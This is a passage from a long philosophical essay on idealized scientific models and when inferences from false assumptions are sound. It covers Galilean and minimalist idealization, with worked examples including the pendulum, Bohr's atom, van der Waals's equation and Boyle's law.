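# Idealized scientific models: when false details still allow sound inferences, and what follows for the learning-and-steering model of the brain

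## What an idealized model is, and what counts as a sound inference from one

A scientific model is a stand-in that scientists study to learn about some part of the world, which philosophers of science call the model's target system. The model may be a physical object, such as a small wooden car in a wind tunnel, or a set of equations, or an imaginary population of animals. Standard examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* include the billiard-ball model of a gas and the Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use to describe how predator and prey populations rise and fall.

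Many models contain statements that their makers know to be false. Astronomers calculating the Earth's path round the Sun treat the Earth as a point. Physicists treat gases as if their molecules exerted no forces on one another, and biologists treat populations as if they were infinite. An idealization is a deliberate false statement about the target system, made for a purpose. Weisberg (2007), in *Three Kinds of Idealization*, uses the word in much the same way, to mean the intentional introduction of distortion into scientific theories.

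Scientists often reach true conclusions from these falsehoods, yet other false models have led able people astray. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, give two examples of failed idealizations from physics: Einstein's static universe, which neither expands nor contracts, and the mechanical structure of the ether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought light travelled through. A gas without forces between its molecules is just as unreal as either. So the fact that a model is false doesn't settle whether scientists may reason from it.

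Philosophers have offered several accounts of what separates sound inferences from unsound ones, mostly with cases from physics, biology and economics in mind. These accounts also bear on the learning-and-steering model of the brain by Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher. Byrnes divides the brain into two subsystems and uses this division to draw conclusions about AI that nobody has built yet.

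### From the model to the target

Reasoning with a model takes three steps. The modeller makes assumptions, works out what follows from them, and applies the result to the target. For example, a physicist can model a clock's pendulum as a point mass on a weightless string, swinging through a small angle without friction. It follows mathematically that the period is $2\pi\sqrt{L/g}$, where $L$ is the length of the string and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity, so an ideal pendulum one metre long takes 2.01 seconds to swing there and back. The mathematics alone does not support the further claim that the clock's real pendulum also takes about 2.01 seconds.

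Applying a model's result to its target can take work even when the two closely resemble each other. Engineers who tow a 1:100 model of a ship through a tank cannot calculate the full-size ship's resistance by multiplying the model's by a hundred. The two resistances are related in a complicated, nonlinear way, as the Stanford Encyclopedia entry points out, and the engineers have to work out that relation in a separate study.

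### Idealization, abstraction, approximation and error

Godfrey-Smith (2006), in *Abstractions, Idealizations, and Evolutionary Biology*, distinguishes abstraction, which leaves things out of a description that remains literally true, from idealization, which treats things as having features that they clearly lack. An astronomer who describes where each planet is at each moment but ignores the planets' colour, temperature and chemistry is abstracting. If she also treats the planets as perfect spheres, which they are not, she is idealizing. Godfrey-Smith credits Martin Thomson-Jones with an essentially identical view, published in 2005.

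A single model usually contains both abstractions and idealizations. Godfrey-Smith's example is the simplest mathematical treatment of natural selection, which follows the variants of a single gene through the generations. It describes a population only by how common each variant is, which is an abstraction. It also assumes that the population is infinitely large, which is an idealization, and that no mutations occur, which is almost certainly one too. The assumption of random mating is probably also an idealization, though it may be literally true of some population. The two labels therefore apply to individual assumptions and seldom to whole models.

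Saying that a model "leaves out" a detail blurs the difference between omitting it and stating something false. A physicist who says that she has left friction out of an equation has normally done more than omit it, because an equation of motion with no friction term describes a body on which no friction acts. Godfrey-Smith remarks that it is hard merely to omit things in mathematics, and that often the modeller has to imagine them away. Some philosophers, unlike him, let abstractions include falsehoods, and *Idealization and abstraction in scientific modeling* treats abstraction and idealization as applications of one mental process, selective attention. For judging inferences, though, it is useful to separate omissions from falsehoods, because a false statement needs a defence from the start, whereas an omission needs one only when somebody draws a conclusion that depends on the omitted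 detail being absent.

Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, defines an approximation as an inexact description of the target system itself, such as "The clock's pendulum takes roughly two seconds." An idealization, for him, is a second system, real or fictitious, some of whose properties describe the target inexactly, as the ideal pendulum does for the clock. This fits fairly well with the definition of idealization as deliberate falsehood, since a description that is false of the real pendulum can be exactly true of the imaginary one.

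Norton first illustrates the difference with a body of unit mass that falls from rest through a thin medium such as air. Its speed $v$ changes at the rate $g - kv$, where $k$ measures the friction, and the solution is

$$v(t) = \frac{g}{k}\left(1 - e^{-kt}\right) = gt - \frac{gkt^2}{2} + \frac{gk^2t^3}{6} - \dots$$

When $k$ is small and the fall has just begun, the first term, $gt$, is nearly right. It is an approximation when used as an inexact description of the real fall. If a physicist then imagines another body falling in a vacuum, that body is what Norton calls an idealization, a fictional system for which $v = gt$ is exactly true.

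That last move can fail because the substitute system doesn't exist or has the wrong properties. Biologists describe the growth of a bacterial colony by a smooth exponential curve. The curve is inexact because the number of bacteria is always whole, but its relative error shrinks as the colony grows. It still isn't exactly true of an infinite colony, for which the equation reduces to "infinity equals infinity" and describes no growth. In another of Norton's cases, the substitute exists but has the wrong properties. As a sphere of radius one is stretched along a single direction into an ever longer ellipsoid, the ratio of its surface area to its volume approaches $3\pi/4$, or about 2.36. The infinitely long shape is a cylinder, whose ratio is 2. Using the cylinder in place of a very long ellipsoid would give an answer 15 per cent too low, although the limiting value of 2.36 is an excellent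 approximation.

An error differs from an idealization in that the people who make it believe it. The eighteenth-century physicists who explained heat as a fluid, caloric, thought that the fluid existed. Mäki (2020), in *Puzzled by Idealizations and Understanding Their Functions*, calls idealizations "strategic falsehoods" to mark the contrast. People give up an error when they find out that it is false, but scientists already know that an idealization is false, so they drop it for other reasons. Some cases are hard to classify. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed in the ether, but they meant some of their mechanical models of it much more literally than others.

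Saatsi (2015), in *Models, Idealisations, and Realism*, thinks the difference between an idealization and an error does not matter when explaining why a false model predicts well. The explanation depends on how the model relates to its target, and what its author believed is not part of that relation. The French physicist Augustin Fresnel derived correct equations for how light divides between reflection and refraction at a surface by assuming an elastic ether that does not exist. Whatever explains his success would explain it equally well if he had meant the ether as a convenient fiction. This seems right, but a practical difference remains. Someone who idealizes knows where the falsehood is and can examine how it affects the result, which someone in error would not know to do.

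### When an inference is sound

Logicians call an argument sound when its premises are all true and its conclusion follows from them. An idealization is a false premise, so an argument that relies on one can't be sound in this sense, and reasoning from models needs another standard. In this report, an inference from a model counts as sound when its conclusion is true of the system being modelled and the modeller can give a reason why the model's falsehoods don't undermine the inference.

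The demand for a reason is meant to exclude luck. Suppose a student underestimates both the length of the clock's pendulum and the strength of gravity by two per cent. The two mistakes cancel exactly in the formula for the period, so the student gets the right answer. But nothing the student knows explains why, and any other pair of mistakes would probably have given a wrong answer. Luo and Chua similarly describe checking idealizations as a way to show that a model's successes are not accidental.

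The falling body shows what a proper reason for trusting an idealized model looks like. Let $g$ be 9.8 metres per second squared and $k$ be 0.1 per second. After one second the body is moving at 9.3 metres per second, and the vacuum formula gives 9.8. The modeller can see from the next term of the series that the formula overshoots by a fraction of about $kt/2$, here five per cent, and can decide whether that matters. After ten seconds the same fraction is a half, so she can tell that the formula is no longer reliable. The true speed is then 62 metres per second, and the formula gives 98. Both calculations falsely assume that there is no air resistance, but the estimated error gives her a reason to trust the first result and distrust the second.

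Reasons of this kind can themselves be true statements. Mäki's example is the economist's assumption of a closed economy, one with no exports or imports. Taken literally, it is false of nearly every country. But an economist who makes it may mean that foreign trade is too small to matter for the purpose at hand, that the model applies only to economies that are closed or nearly so, that the assumption makes the mathematics manageable, or that a later version of the model will drop it. Only the first two claims give grounds to believe a conclusion. Easier mathematics explains why the economist made the assumption but has no bearing on whether the result is true. A promise to drop the assumption later gives no support until someone has done so.

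Epistemologists have a related dispute over whether a person can come to know something by inferring it from a false premise. In a stock example, a lecturer counts 53 people in a room of 52 and correctly concludes that a hundred handouts will be enough. Kohl denies that knowledge in measurement cases like this comes from the false premise. If the lecturer knows the conclusion, the lecturer infers it from other things he or she knows on reflection. An obvious candidate is that the count cannot be off by more than a few, which is the sort of claim Mäki describes.

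Saatsi proposes a general form for such reasons. On his account, a false assumption does not undermine a prediction if it entails a less specific truth and any other assumption that entails that truth would give the same prediction. In his toy example, a scientist represents a structure as four nodes, each linked to the other three. The real structure has six nodes, each linked to three others. If the laws of nature make the behaviour of any structure with fewer than eight nodes depend only on whether every node has three links, the scientist predicts correctly despite having the wrong number of nodes and the wrong pattern of connections, because the false description entails that every node has three links. Saatsi stipulates the laws in his example, but in research they are often in doubt, and then the modeller's reason is only as good as the evidence for them.

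A good record of prediction is not reason enough to trust every inference from a model. Saatsi gives the example of Ptolemy's astronomy, in which the planets ride on small circles that are themselves carried round larger ones. It predicted impressively but, in his view, did not capture the real structure of the solar system. Such a record gives some support to further predictions of the same kind, but very little to conclusions of a different kind. Ptolemy's model of the Moon predicted its position in the sky fairly well, but it also put the Moon nearly twice as far from the Earth at some times as at others, so the Moon should have looked almost twice as wide when it was closest. Godfrey-Smith describes a related mistake, which he considers characteristic of idealization, in which people pretend for simplicity that some features of a system do not exist, do well with the simple description,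 and conclude that the system has no other features.

Modellers also can't determine whether an inference is sound by comparing the model with the complete truth about its target. Luo and Chua stress that nobody ever has that truth; scientists have only other models and measurements. The reason to trust an inference has to come from what scientists do have, and philosophers disagree about where to look for it.

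### Three kinds of idealization

Discussions of idealization now usually start from Weisberg's division of it into three kinds. In Galilean idealization, scientists simplify to solve a problem and expect to remove the simplification later. In minimalist idealization, they build a model that keeps only the factors that make a difference to the thing being explained. In multiple-models idealization, they build several models of one target, which serve different purposes and may contradict one another.

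Elliott-Graves and Weisberg (2014), in *Idealization*, hold that each type of idealization has its own justification, so a defence that works for one may fail for another. Mäki objects to the word "kinds" and prefers to speak of the different functions that idealizations perform. The objection has some force, because the same false assumption can serve different functions for different users. An engineer may assume a vacuum only as a first step before adding air resistance, while a teacher explaining why a hammer and a coin fall side by side does not intend to add it.

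## Galilean idealization: simplifications that can later be removed

An engineer who first assumes a vacuum and later adds air resistance is using a method that the philosopher Ernan McMullin traced back to Galileo. In *Galilean Idealization* (1985), McMullin asked whether such simplification leads scientists away from the truth. He argued that when scientists simplify a model and then successfully put back what they left out, they gain evidence that the model was partly true from the start. Luo and Chua read McMullin as replying to the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, who had recently argued that explanation in physics has little to do with truth.

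### Simplifying and adding back

On McMullin's account, scientists simplify because they cannot handle a complicated situation all at once and would rather understand part of it than none of it. Galileo also simplified because he thought that when several causes act together, people can understand the result only by studying each cause separately and then combining them. Gravity and air resistance both affect a falling stone, so he first looked for the law describing gravity's effect.

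*Close Idealizations of the Galilean Kind* (Bakshi 2022) sets out McMullin's distinction between two ways scientists separate causes. In causal idealization, an experimenter removes or weakens the disturbing causes, or imagines them gone where removing them is impossible. In construct idealization, a modeller leaves the situation as it is and simplifies the description of it. The modeller may know about a factor and set it aside, as physicists do with the forces between gas molecules, or may leave something unspecified because nobody knows enough about it yet. McMullin's example of such a gap is Rutherford's atom, a heavy nucleus with electrons around it, which later physicists described in more detail.

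Newton's work on the planets shows how omitted details can be added back in several steps. Schindler, in *Theoretical fertility McMullin-style*, takes this example from the philosopher Imre Lakatos and finds McMullin's idea in it. Newton first treated the Sun as infinitely massive, so that it stayed still while a planet moved round it. He then let the Sun and the planets move about a common centre of gravity. He also treated the planets as points at first, and later as spheres. Anyone who understood the first model could have listed these improvements in advance, so nobody had to find them by trial and error.

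McMullin stressed this last feature. A correction counts in a model's favour only if it is not ad hoc, meaning the modeller did not choose it just to get the right answer. In a good model, he thought, the modeller can tell from the simplifications what to correct.

### The pendulum with its corrections

The ideal pendulum has the same structure. If $\theta$ is the angle between the string and the vertical, Newton's laws give

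$$\frac{d^2\theta}{dt^2} = -\frac{g}{L}\sin\theta .$$

This equation is awkward to solve, so physicists replace $\sin\theta$ with $\theta$, although the two are equal only at zero. The period is then $T_0 = 2\pi\sqrt{L/g}$, the same for every width of swing. For a 1-metre pendulum with $g = 9.81\ \text{m/s}^2$, it is 2.006 seconds.

The replacement overstates the pull back towards the centre, by 2 per cent at 20 degrees and by 57 per cent at 90 degrees. A real pendulum therefore returns more slowly than the formula implies. Putting $\sin\theta$ back gives a series in the largest angle of the swing, $\theta_0$, measured in radians:

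$$T = T_0\left(1 + \frac{\theta_0^2}{16} + \frac{11\,\theta_0^4}{3072} + \dots\right)$$

| Largest angle | Simple formula | With the first correction | Full solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 2.006 s | 2.007 s | 2.007 s |
| 20° | 2.006 s | 2.021 s | 2.021 s |
| 90° | 2.006 s | 2.315 s | 2.368 s |
| 170° | 2.006 s | 3.110 s | 4.894 s |

At 20 degrees the first correction adds 0.76 per cent and accounts for nearly all of the error. At 90 degrees the true period is 18 per cent longer than the simple formula gives, and the first correction accounts for only 15 of those 18 percentage points. At 170 degrees even the corrected formula is badly wrong. A string would go slack above 90 degrees, so the last row of the table holds only for a weight on a light, rigid rod.

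As with the falling body, the correction also shows where the simple model stops working. Luo and Chua regard finding such boundaries as part of the purpose of de-idealization, which means checking an idealized model by making its false assumptions more realistic. Where the boundary lies depends on what the user needs. An error of 0.05 per cent at 5 degrees is too small to notice in a classroom experiment, but a clock whose pendulum swings that far would lose 41 seconds a day if it were built to the simple formula.

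A physicist can put friction back in the same way, by adding a term to the equation. If air resistance proportional to speed halves the width of the swing every minute, it lengthens the period by only about 14 millionths of a second. After doing this calculation, she knows, rather than hopes, that she can ignore the air when working out the period of such a pendulum.

### From successful correction to partial truth

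When physicists replace one of the ideal pendulum's assumptions with something they believe is nearer the truth, its predictions improve, and the same happens with many other models. There would be no reason to expect this if the ideal pendulum were only a convenient recipe for calculating periods and bore no resemblance to real pendulums. In a passage that Saatsi quotes, McMullin called this "a strong argument for a moderate version of scientific realism". Scientific realism is the view that successful theories are at least approximately true, including what they state about things nobody can observe.

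The argument depends on ruling out ad hoc corrections. An astronomer who adds another circle to Ptolemy's system may fit the planets' positions better, but has no other reason to choose that circle. The physicist who restores $\sin\theta$ already had a reason to do so, because gravity's pull along the arc is proportional to $\sin\theta$.

The philosopher Daniel Nolan doubted that a theory deserves separate credit for being easy to repair. He compared it to praising a pupil with the words "Could do better". Schindler answers that Nolan overlooked McMullin's reasons, especially the requirement that the repairs come from relaxing the original simplifications. That seems a fair answer to Nolan, but it leaves a gap in McMullin's argument. McMullin held that relaxing the simplifications improves a model only if the original model idealizes the real structure of the object, which Bakshi calls "a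 cheap way out". Someone who doubts that successful models resemble their targets will ask why a correction could not succeed for some other reason, and McMullin's own favourite example seems to be a case where one did.

### Bohr's atom and Sommerfeld's correction

In 1913 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr described the hydrogen atom as an electron circling a nucleus in one of a set of permitted orbits. In his model, the atom gives off light only when the electron drops from one orbit to another. Bohr kept the nucleus at rest, as if it were infinitely heavy, and used Newton's mechanics for the electron. He also assumed that an electron in orbit does not radiate, although the electrodynamics of the time implied that it must. From the charge and mass of the electron, the speed of light and Planck's constant, he calculated the Rydberg constant, which fixes the wavelengths of hydrogen's spectral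 lines. His result agreed with measurement to three figures.

The fixed nucleus was easy to correct. In Bohr's model, the corresponding constant for ionized helium, a helium atom with one electron left, was exactly 4 times hydrogen's. The spectroscopist Alfred Fowler objected that the measured ratio was 4.0016. Bohr replied by letting the nucleus move. A hydrogen nucleus is about 1,836 times as heavy as an electron and a helium nucleus about 7,300 times, so the correction lowers hydrogen's constant slightly more than helium's, which raises the ratio to 4.0016.

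In 1916 the German physicist Arnold Sommerfeld added relativity to Bohr's model of the atom, which had ignored it. The electron in Bohr's smallest orbit moves at about 1/137 of the speed of light, so relativity should change its energy by something like one part in 19,000. Sommerfeld worked out relativistic elliptical orbits and derived the fine structure of hydrogen's spectrum, in which what look like single lines are actually several lines close together. For slow electrons his theory reduces to Bohr's. Luo and Chua conclude that Bohr's main results did not depend on ignoring relativity, which seems right.

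McMullin also wanted to conclude that Bohr's model roughly fits the real structure of the atom. But electrons do not travel round nuclei in definite orbits. Vickers argues in *Historical Magic in Old Quantum Theory?* that it will be difficult to explain Bohr's success with ionized helium by the approximate truth of the assumptions behind it, and almost certainly impossible to explain Sommerfeld's success that way. Paul Dirac's 1928 relativistic quantum theory yields the same energy formula as Sommerfeld's, but it has no orbits and includes electron spin, which Sommerfeld did not know about. Schindler also finds that the case does not support McMullin's argument for realism, and in *Theoretical Fertility without Novel Success* (2018) he denies that the model's capacity to absorb anomalies came from de-idealization.

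Despite this case, successful corrections may still be some evidence for a model. Bohr was right that hydrogen has discrete energy levels and that the light it emits carries off the difference between two of them, and quantum mechanics retains both claims. But physicists could not tell from the corrections which parts of the model were true. In 1916 someone could have used Sommerfeld's result to argue for the orbits just as well as for the energy levels.

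Bokulich (2011), in *How scientific models can explain*, draws a different lesson from Bohr's atom. She argues that false models can genuinely explain, and that Bohr's model explains hydrogen's spectrum even though no series of corrections turns it into the atom of quantum mechanics. If she is right, a model need not be fully correctable to explain. Schindler (2014), in *Explanatory fictions*, objects that she wants such fictions to explain independently but counts them as explanatory only once they have been justified. Either way, a physicist who infers something about real hydrogen from Bohr's orbits needs a reason to trust the inference. Quantum mechanics now provides one for the energy levels, because it reproduces the values that Bohr's model gives.

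### Can scientists reverse their simplifications?

Some critics doubt that scientists actually de-idealize models in the way philosophers describe. Knuuttila and Morgan (2019), in *Deidealization*, object to the picture of a modeller who starts with the full complexity of the world, simplifies it step by step, and could reverse those steps. Scientists often start with something already simple, such as a set of equations borrowed from another field, so they have no fuller description to return to.

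Even when modellers know what they left out, they may be unable to add it back without changing the rest of the model. Knuuttila and Morgan take their examples from economics, where a model may assume that some factors are absent, some are negligible and others are constant. An absent factor may interact with those already in the model, so adding it changes them. Factors that are negligible individually may matter in combination. The mathematics can also make a model's assumptions so interdependent that changing one means rebuilding the whole model.

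Their most telling example is the "economic man" of the American economist Frank Knight, an imaginary person with perfect knowledge and perfect foresight. Knight later described him as no better than a slot machine, because someone who already knows everything never has to think. To make him realistic, an economist would have to add the ability to reason as well as some ignorance. No equation has a term for reasoning that was set to zero and could now be restored.

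Knuuttila and Morgan describe the work scientists do to make models more realistic as creative. Their example is turning the economist's abstract notion of utility, the value a person gets from something, into a measure that a hospital can use. Health economists first have to decide what utility means for a patient. They choose a scale, usually from 0 for death to 1 for full health, and treat its steps as equal, which is a new idealization. They also have to allow for age, family circumstances and many other factors, and then fit the result to particular patients, treatments and health systems. A version that works in one place may fail in another, as often happens with field experiments on reducing poverty.

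Weisberg objects to the ultimate goal of Galilean idealization, which he takes to be complete representation, a model with every distortion removed and every detail restored. Nobody has a complete representation of anything. If only such a representation could justify an idealization, physicists in the 1920s had no justification for using Bohr's model, since they knew nothing of what is inside a proton. The philosopher Robert Batterman, whom Knuuttila and Morgan cite, finds it paradoxical to justify an idealization now by the prospect of eliminating it later.

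A complete representation seems especially far off in cosmology, which models the whole universe. In the standard models, matter is spread evenly through space. Roberto Torretti, a philosopher of physics, argued in 2000 that correcting these models would require information about the universe in its full complexity, and said he could find no cosmologist doing it. Weatherall (2025), in *Spacetime Models for Cosmology*, replies that cosmologists mostly use the models at the very large scales they can observe, and that partial corrections have already added to their knowledge.

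Angela Potochnik goes further than the other critics. In a 2017 book that Luo and Chua discuss, she calls idealizations both rampant and unchecked. She argues that some are permanent because scientists do not aim to remove them, particularly when they help to bring out the causes of interest or when the full problem is too hard for anyone to calculate. She also says that scientists put little effort into controlling the influence of their idealizations, and that they leave factors out without first showing that each one is unimportant.

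### Luo and Chua's weaker forms of de-idealization

Luo and Chua accept much of this criticism but think it applies only to what they call full de-idealization, the comparison of a model with a complete representation of its target. They point out that McMullin wrote of adding complexities back gradually, and that Sommerfeld improved Bohr's atom while still treating the proton as having no inner structure. On their account, a modeller only has to show that the idealized model is close enough to a more realistic representation in the respects that matter for the purpose. That representation may itself be idealized, as long as there are independent reasons to think it is closer to the truth. Their analogy is a stick figure, which is close enough to a person for studying how arms and legs swing in walking but not for studying facial expressions.

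The strictest of their three forms works within a single family of models. The ideal gas law, $PV = nRT$, assumes that molecules take up no room and exert no forces on one another. The Dutch physicist Johannes van der Waals added a constant for each:

$$\left(P + \frac{an^2}{V^2}\right)(V - nb) = nRT$$

Here $a$ measures the attraction between molecules and $b$ the volume they take up, and setting both to zero gives the ideal gas law. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin in a 25-litre vessel, the pressures given by the two equations differ by 0.4 per cent. In a half-litre vessel, the ideal gas law gives 50 bar and van der Waals's equation gives 40. Van der Waals's equation is also idealized, since it treats molecules as hard spheres, but it is accurate enough to show that the ideal gas law is safe to use for the large vessel but not the small one.

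Physicists can't always find a constant to adjust like this. Some assumptions are too entangled to correct one at a time, a difficulty central to Collin Rice's account of idealization. For such cases Luo and Chua propose comparing different families of models, and their main example is the black hole. The earliest models were perfectly symmetrical and contained a singularity, where the curvature of spacetime becomes infinite. Many physicists suspected that the symmetry had produced it. In the 1960s Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking proved that singularities occur without this symmetry, given some general conditions. One condition was a trapped surface, a region's boundary from which even outgoing light is drawn inwards. It was unclear whether such surfaces would ever form until Demetrios Christodoulou showed in 2009 that they can form under generic conditions.

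The word "singularity" changed its meaning between the earlier work and the theorems. In the theorems it means a path through spacetime that ends after a finite length and cannot continue, which does not always involve infinite curvature. Luo and Chua think the two notions are close enough for the later work to support the earlier. They also allow comparisons across fields, as when physicists argue that gravitational waves carry energy because they resemble electromagnetic waves, which are known to carry it. They are more cautious about this kind of argument, and say only that it works if the resemblance is physical as well as mathematical.

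Their third form compares a model with measurements. As physicists repeatedly refine the model, its predictions must get closer to measurements made in different ways, and the remaining errors indicate what to change next. Newton's theory at first seemed to account for only about half of the observed rotation of the Moon's orbit, until the French mathematician Alexis Clairaut carried the calculation a stage further and recovered the rest. The predictions of Bohr's model also improved for some years, but physicists then found discrepancies that no refinement would remove. They began to give up the model even before Schrödinger's theory replaced it.

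McMullin would have resisted this third form, because he distrusted corrections that had no theoretical justification, however well they fitted the data. His example was the early quantum theory of electrons and light, in which physicists removed infinite quantities by a procedure they could not justify. Luo and Chua reply that the theory's predictions kept improving over a very wide range of experiments, so physicists had some reason to rely on it well before they understood, in the 1970s, why the procedure worked.

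### How far the reply succeeds

The reply succeeds against the demand for complete representation. We don't need a full description of a pendulum to find out that the simple formula gives a period 0.76 per cent too low for a swing of 20 degrees from vertical. The reply also removes Batterman's paradox in cases like this one, because a correction that somebody has already made justifies the simplification.

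Luo and Chua's reply to Knuuttila and Morgan is less complete. They are right that checking a model doesn't require retracing the steps that led to it, and Knuuttila and Morgan partly agree, since they also describe economists learning from the errors that remain after fitting a model to data. But Luo and Chua take their cases from physics, where researchers can usually tell from well-tested theory which of two models is more realistic, and often how far apart their results will be. An economist who adds children to a model of workers and pensioners has made it more realistic in one respect, but hasn't learned how much error the other assumptions cause. With so little background theory, a modeller may be able to make the correction and still have little reason to trust the result.

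Potochnik may well be right that scientists leave many idealizations unchecked. Luo and Chua show that physicists check some of the important ones, which is compatible with her description of science as a whole. Even if she is right, the unchecked idealizations may still need checking, because a conclusion that relies on them may be true only by luck.

The weakest part of the reply is the appeal to measurement. Luo and Chua mention the worry that their account is too permissive, and they would give up the name "de-idealization" for this form if it still counts as a justification. The name matters less than what the measurements justify. One of their examples is the Ising model, which represents a magnet or a fluid as a grid of sites, each in one of two states. In the 1960s it gained acceptance as a model of how fluids behave near the critical point, where liquid and gas become indistinguishable.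 For one exponent that describes this behaviour, the model gave 5.2, the older theories gave 3, and experiments suggested about 4.2. The model was only slightly closer to experiment than the older theories, and the case for it rests much more on the closer agreement that physicists reached later.

As with Ptolemy's astronomy, even close and lasting agreement with measurements does not establish that the mechanism in Bohr's model is real. Physicists had good reason to trust the model for the wavelengths of hydrogen's spectral lines, and they still use it as a first approximation to hydrogen's energy levels. But neither the measurements nor Sommerfeld's correction gave them good grounds for believing that the electron follows the orbits the model describes.

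## Minimalist idealization: false statements about factors that make no difference

Boyle's law states that the pressure of a gas at constant temperature is inversely proportional to its volume. Physicists still explain it by assuming that gas molecules never collide, although they have had van der Waals's more realistic equation since 1873. Minimalists defend the assumption on the grounds that it is false only about something that makes no difference to Boyle's law, so it never needs correcting. On the Galilean view, by contrast, it looks like a simplification that should have been removed by now.

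Michael Strevens, a philosopher at New York University, gives the most detailed version of this defence in *Depth* (2011). He calls it the kairetic account of explanation, after the Greek *kairos*, a decisive point. He thinks that explaining a phenomenon means describing how it comes about, but that a good explanation mentions only the causes that determine whether it happens at all.

### From causes to difference-makers

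When a brick breaks a window, the Moon's gravity very slightly alters the brick's path, and the brick's exact speed affects where the cracks run. Strevens leaves it to physics to describe such influences and offers no theory of causation of his own. His account is a procedure for picking out the influences that matter, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* sets out the procedure step by step.

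The procedure starts from a causal model, a set of true statements about laws and initial conditions that together entail the event. The derivation must go from causes to effects. An investigator could deduce the brick's speed from the pattern of broken glass, but that would not explain why the brick was moving so fast.

The explainer then tries removing each statement in turn. If the others still entail that the window breaks, she leaves it out. This removes the statements about the Moon's gravity and the brick's colour. If she can't remove a statement, she makes it as general as she can while keeping the entailment. "The brick weighed two kilograms and hit the glass at ten metres per second" becomes "The brick was heavy enough and fast enough to break glass of this kind". Whatever remains is a difference-maker. The brick's having a mass and speed in the right range made a difference to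 whether the window broke, but its moving at exactly ten metres per second did not.

Loosening can also go too far. In an example from Weatherson's *Explanation, Idealisation and the Goldilocks Problem*, Sam is vomiting after eating a carton of raw eggs. Mentioning that somebody bought the eggs at midday would add nothing useful. But "Sam either ate a carton of raw eggs or drank a bottle of vodka" is a worse explanation than the eggs alone, even though it is true and, given suitable laws, entails the vomiting. Strevens rules it out with a requirement he calls cohesion. The different ways in which a loosened statement could be true must form a connected set from the point of view of fundamental physics. Throws of a brick at anything from 5 to 30 miles per hour pass this test because they form a continuous range. The statement about Sam fails it because no intermediate cases connect poisoning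 by eggs to poisoning by vodka.

Strevens explains regularities in much the same way as single events. The explanation of Boyle's law describes the mechanism at work in every gas sample that obeys the law, and leaves out whatever is peculiar to one sample.

### Boyle's law without collisions

Suppose that $N$ molecules of mass $m$ are flying about in a box of volume $V$ and length $\ell$. A molecule that moves along the box at speed $v_x$ hits the right-hand wall once every $2\ell/v_x$ seconds. It bounces straight back, and so delivers momentum of $2mv_x$ each time. The average force on the wall is therefore $mv_x^2/\ell$. Dividing by the area of the wall and adding up all the molecules gives

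$$PV = Nm\,\overline{v_x^2},$$

where the bar stands for an average over the molecules. Temperature fixes that average. At constant temperature $PV$ is therefore constant, which is Boyle's law.

This calculation assumes that every molecule crosses the box without hitting another. In ordinary air a molecule collides several billion times a second and travels less than a ten-thousandth of a millimetre between collisions, so the assumption is far from true. But the pressure depends only on how many molecules hit the wall each second and how fast they move. In a thin gas at equilibrium, collisions hardly affect either number because, on average, for every molecule that one collision turns away from the wall, another collision sends one towards it.

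Sullivan and Khalifa (2019), in *Idealizations and Understanding*, confirm this with a formula that puts the interactions between molecules back in. Physicists call it the virial expansion:

$$\frac{PV}{NkT} = 1 + \frac{B}{V} + \frac{C}{V^2} + \dots$$

Here $T$ is the temperature and $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. The term with $B$ represents interactions between pairs of molecules, the term with $C$ represents interactions among three at a time, and so on. In a thin gas, the volume is large relative to the number of molecules, so these terms almost vanish, leaving the ideal gas law, which includes Boyle's law.

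Van der Waals's equation shows roughly where interactions between molecules start to affect whether a gas roughly obeys Boyle's law. When a mole of carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin expands from 25 litres to 50, $PV$ rises by only 0.2 per cent, so the interactions make no difference to whether the gas roughly obeys the law. When it expands from half a litre to one litre, $PV$ rises by 12 per cent, because the interactions have a large effect in a dense gas.

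However, Doyle, Egan and colleagues point out in *Non-Factive Understanding* that a gas whose particles never interacted would never reach equilibrium, so it would have no well-defined pressure or temperature. The assumption that molecules never interact therefore contradicts something else the derivation needs. Strevens could reply that Boyle's law takes equilibrium for granted, since he allows an explanation to treat some facts as its framework. Interactions help to explain how a gas reaches equilibrium, but they make no further difference to the law once it has.

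### Setting a factor to zero or infinity

A modeller who has found that a factor makes no difference can idealize it by giving it an extreme value, such as zero for the size of a molecule or infinity for the size of a population. She could instead leave the factor out or state that its effect is small, but Strevens gives two reasons for using the extreme value. It keeps the calculation simple, and it shows other people clearly that the factor is irrelevant. Readers who know that molecules collide will notice that the derivation of Boyle's law assumes they don't, and will infer that collisions don't matter here.

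Weatherson reads Strevens as interpreting such statements loosely, much as we interpret someone who calls Brazil triangular. "The effect is zero" then means that the effect lies in some small range that includes zero. Mäki's economist, who assumes a closed economy because foreign trade is too small to matter, makes the same sort of claim. On this reading, the idealization expresses a true claim, and that claim supports the inference.

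A modeller cannot remove every factor by setting a number to zero. Strevens gives an example from population genetics in *The Structure of Asymptotic Idealization*. In places with malaria, the gene for sickle-cell anaemia persists because one copy of it protects against malaria, although two copies cause the disease. The explanation relies on natural selection alone, so biologists leave out mutation and genetic drift, the chance variation in which genes reach the next generation. They can remove mutation by setting its probability to zero, but no single number in the model controls drift, because it comes from the randomness of reproduction itself.

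Biologists remove drift from their models by assuming an infinite population. As with Norton's infinite colony of bacteria, the assumption makes no sense if taken literally. In a population with infinitely many organisms of type A and infinitely many of type B, neither type makes up a definite share of the whole.

Strevens's solution is to reach the idealized model as the limit of finite ones. In his example, type A makes up 50 per cent of the present generation and can be expected to make up 60 per cent of the next. The modeller works out the chances for a population of 10, then for 25, 50, 100 and so on, and restates each result in terms of shares, without the population's size. If chance acts on each organism independently, the actual share typically differs from 60 per cent by about 15 percentage points in a population of 10, and by about 1.5 points in a population of 1,000. In the limit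 the difference disappears, and type A always makes up exactly 60 per cent of the next generation. Strevens stipulates that this limiting model represents an infinite population, though no infinite number appears in it.

Norton would call the limiting result an approximation to what happens in a large finite population. Strevens thinks this description is incomplete, because biologists use models without drift not only to calculate but also to explain real evolutionary changes. On either view, anyone who applies such a model to a real population needs assurance that the population is large enough for drift not to affect the result.

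### Woodward's difference-makers

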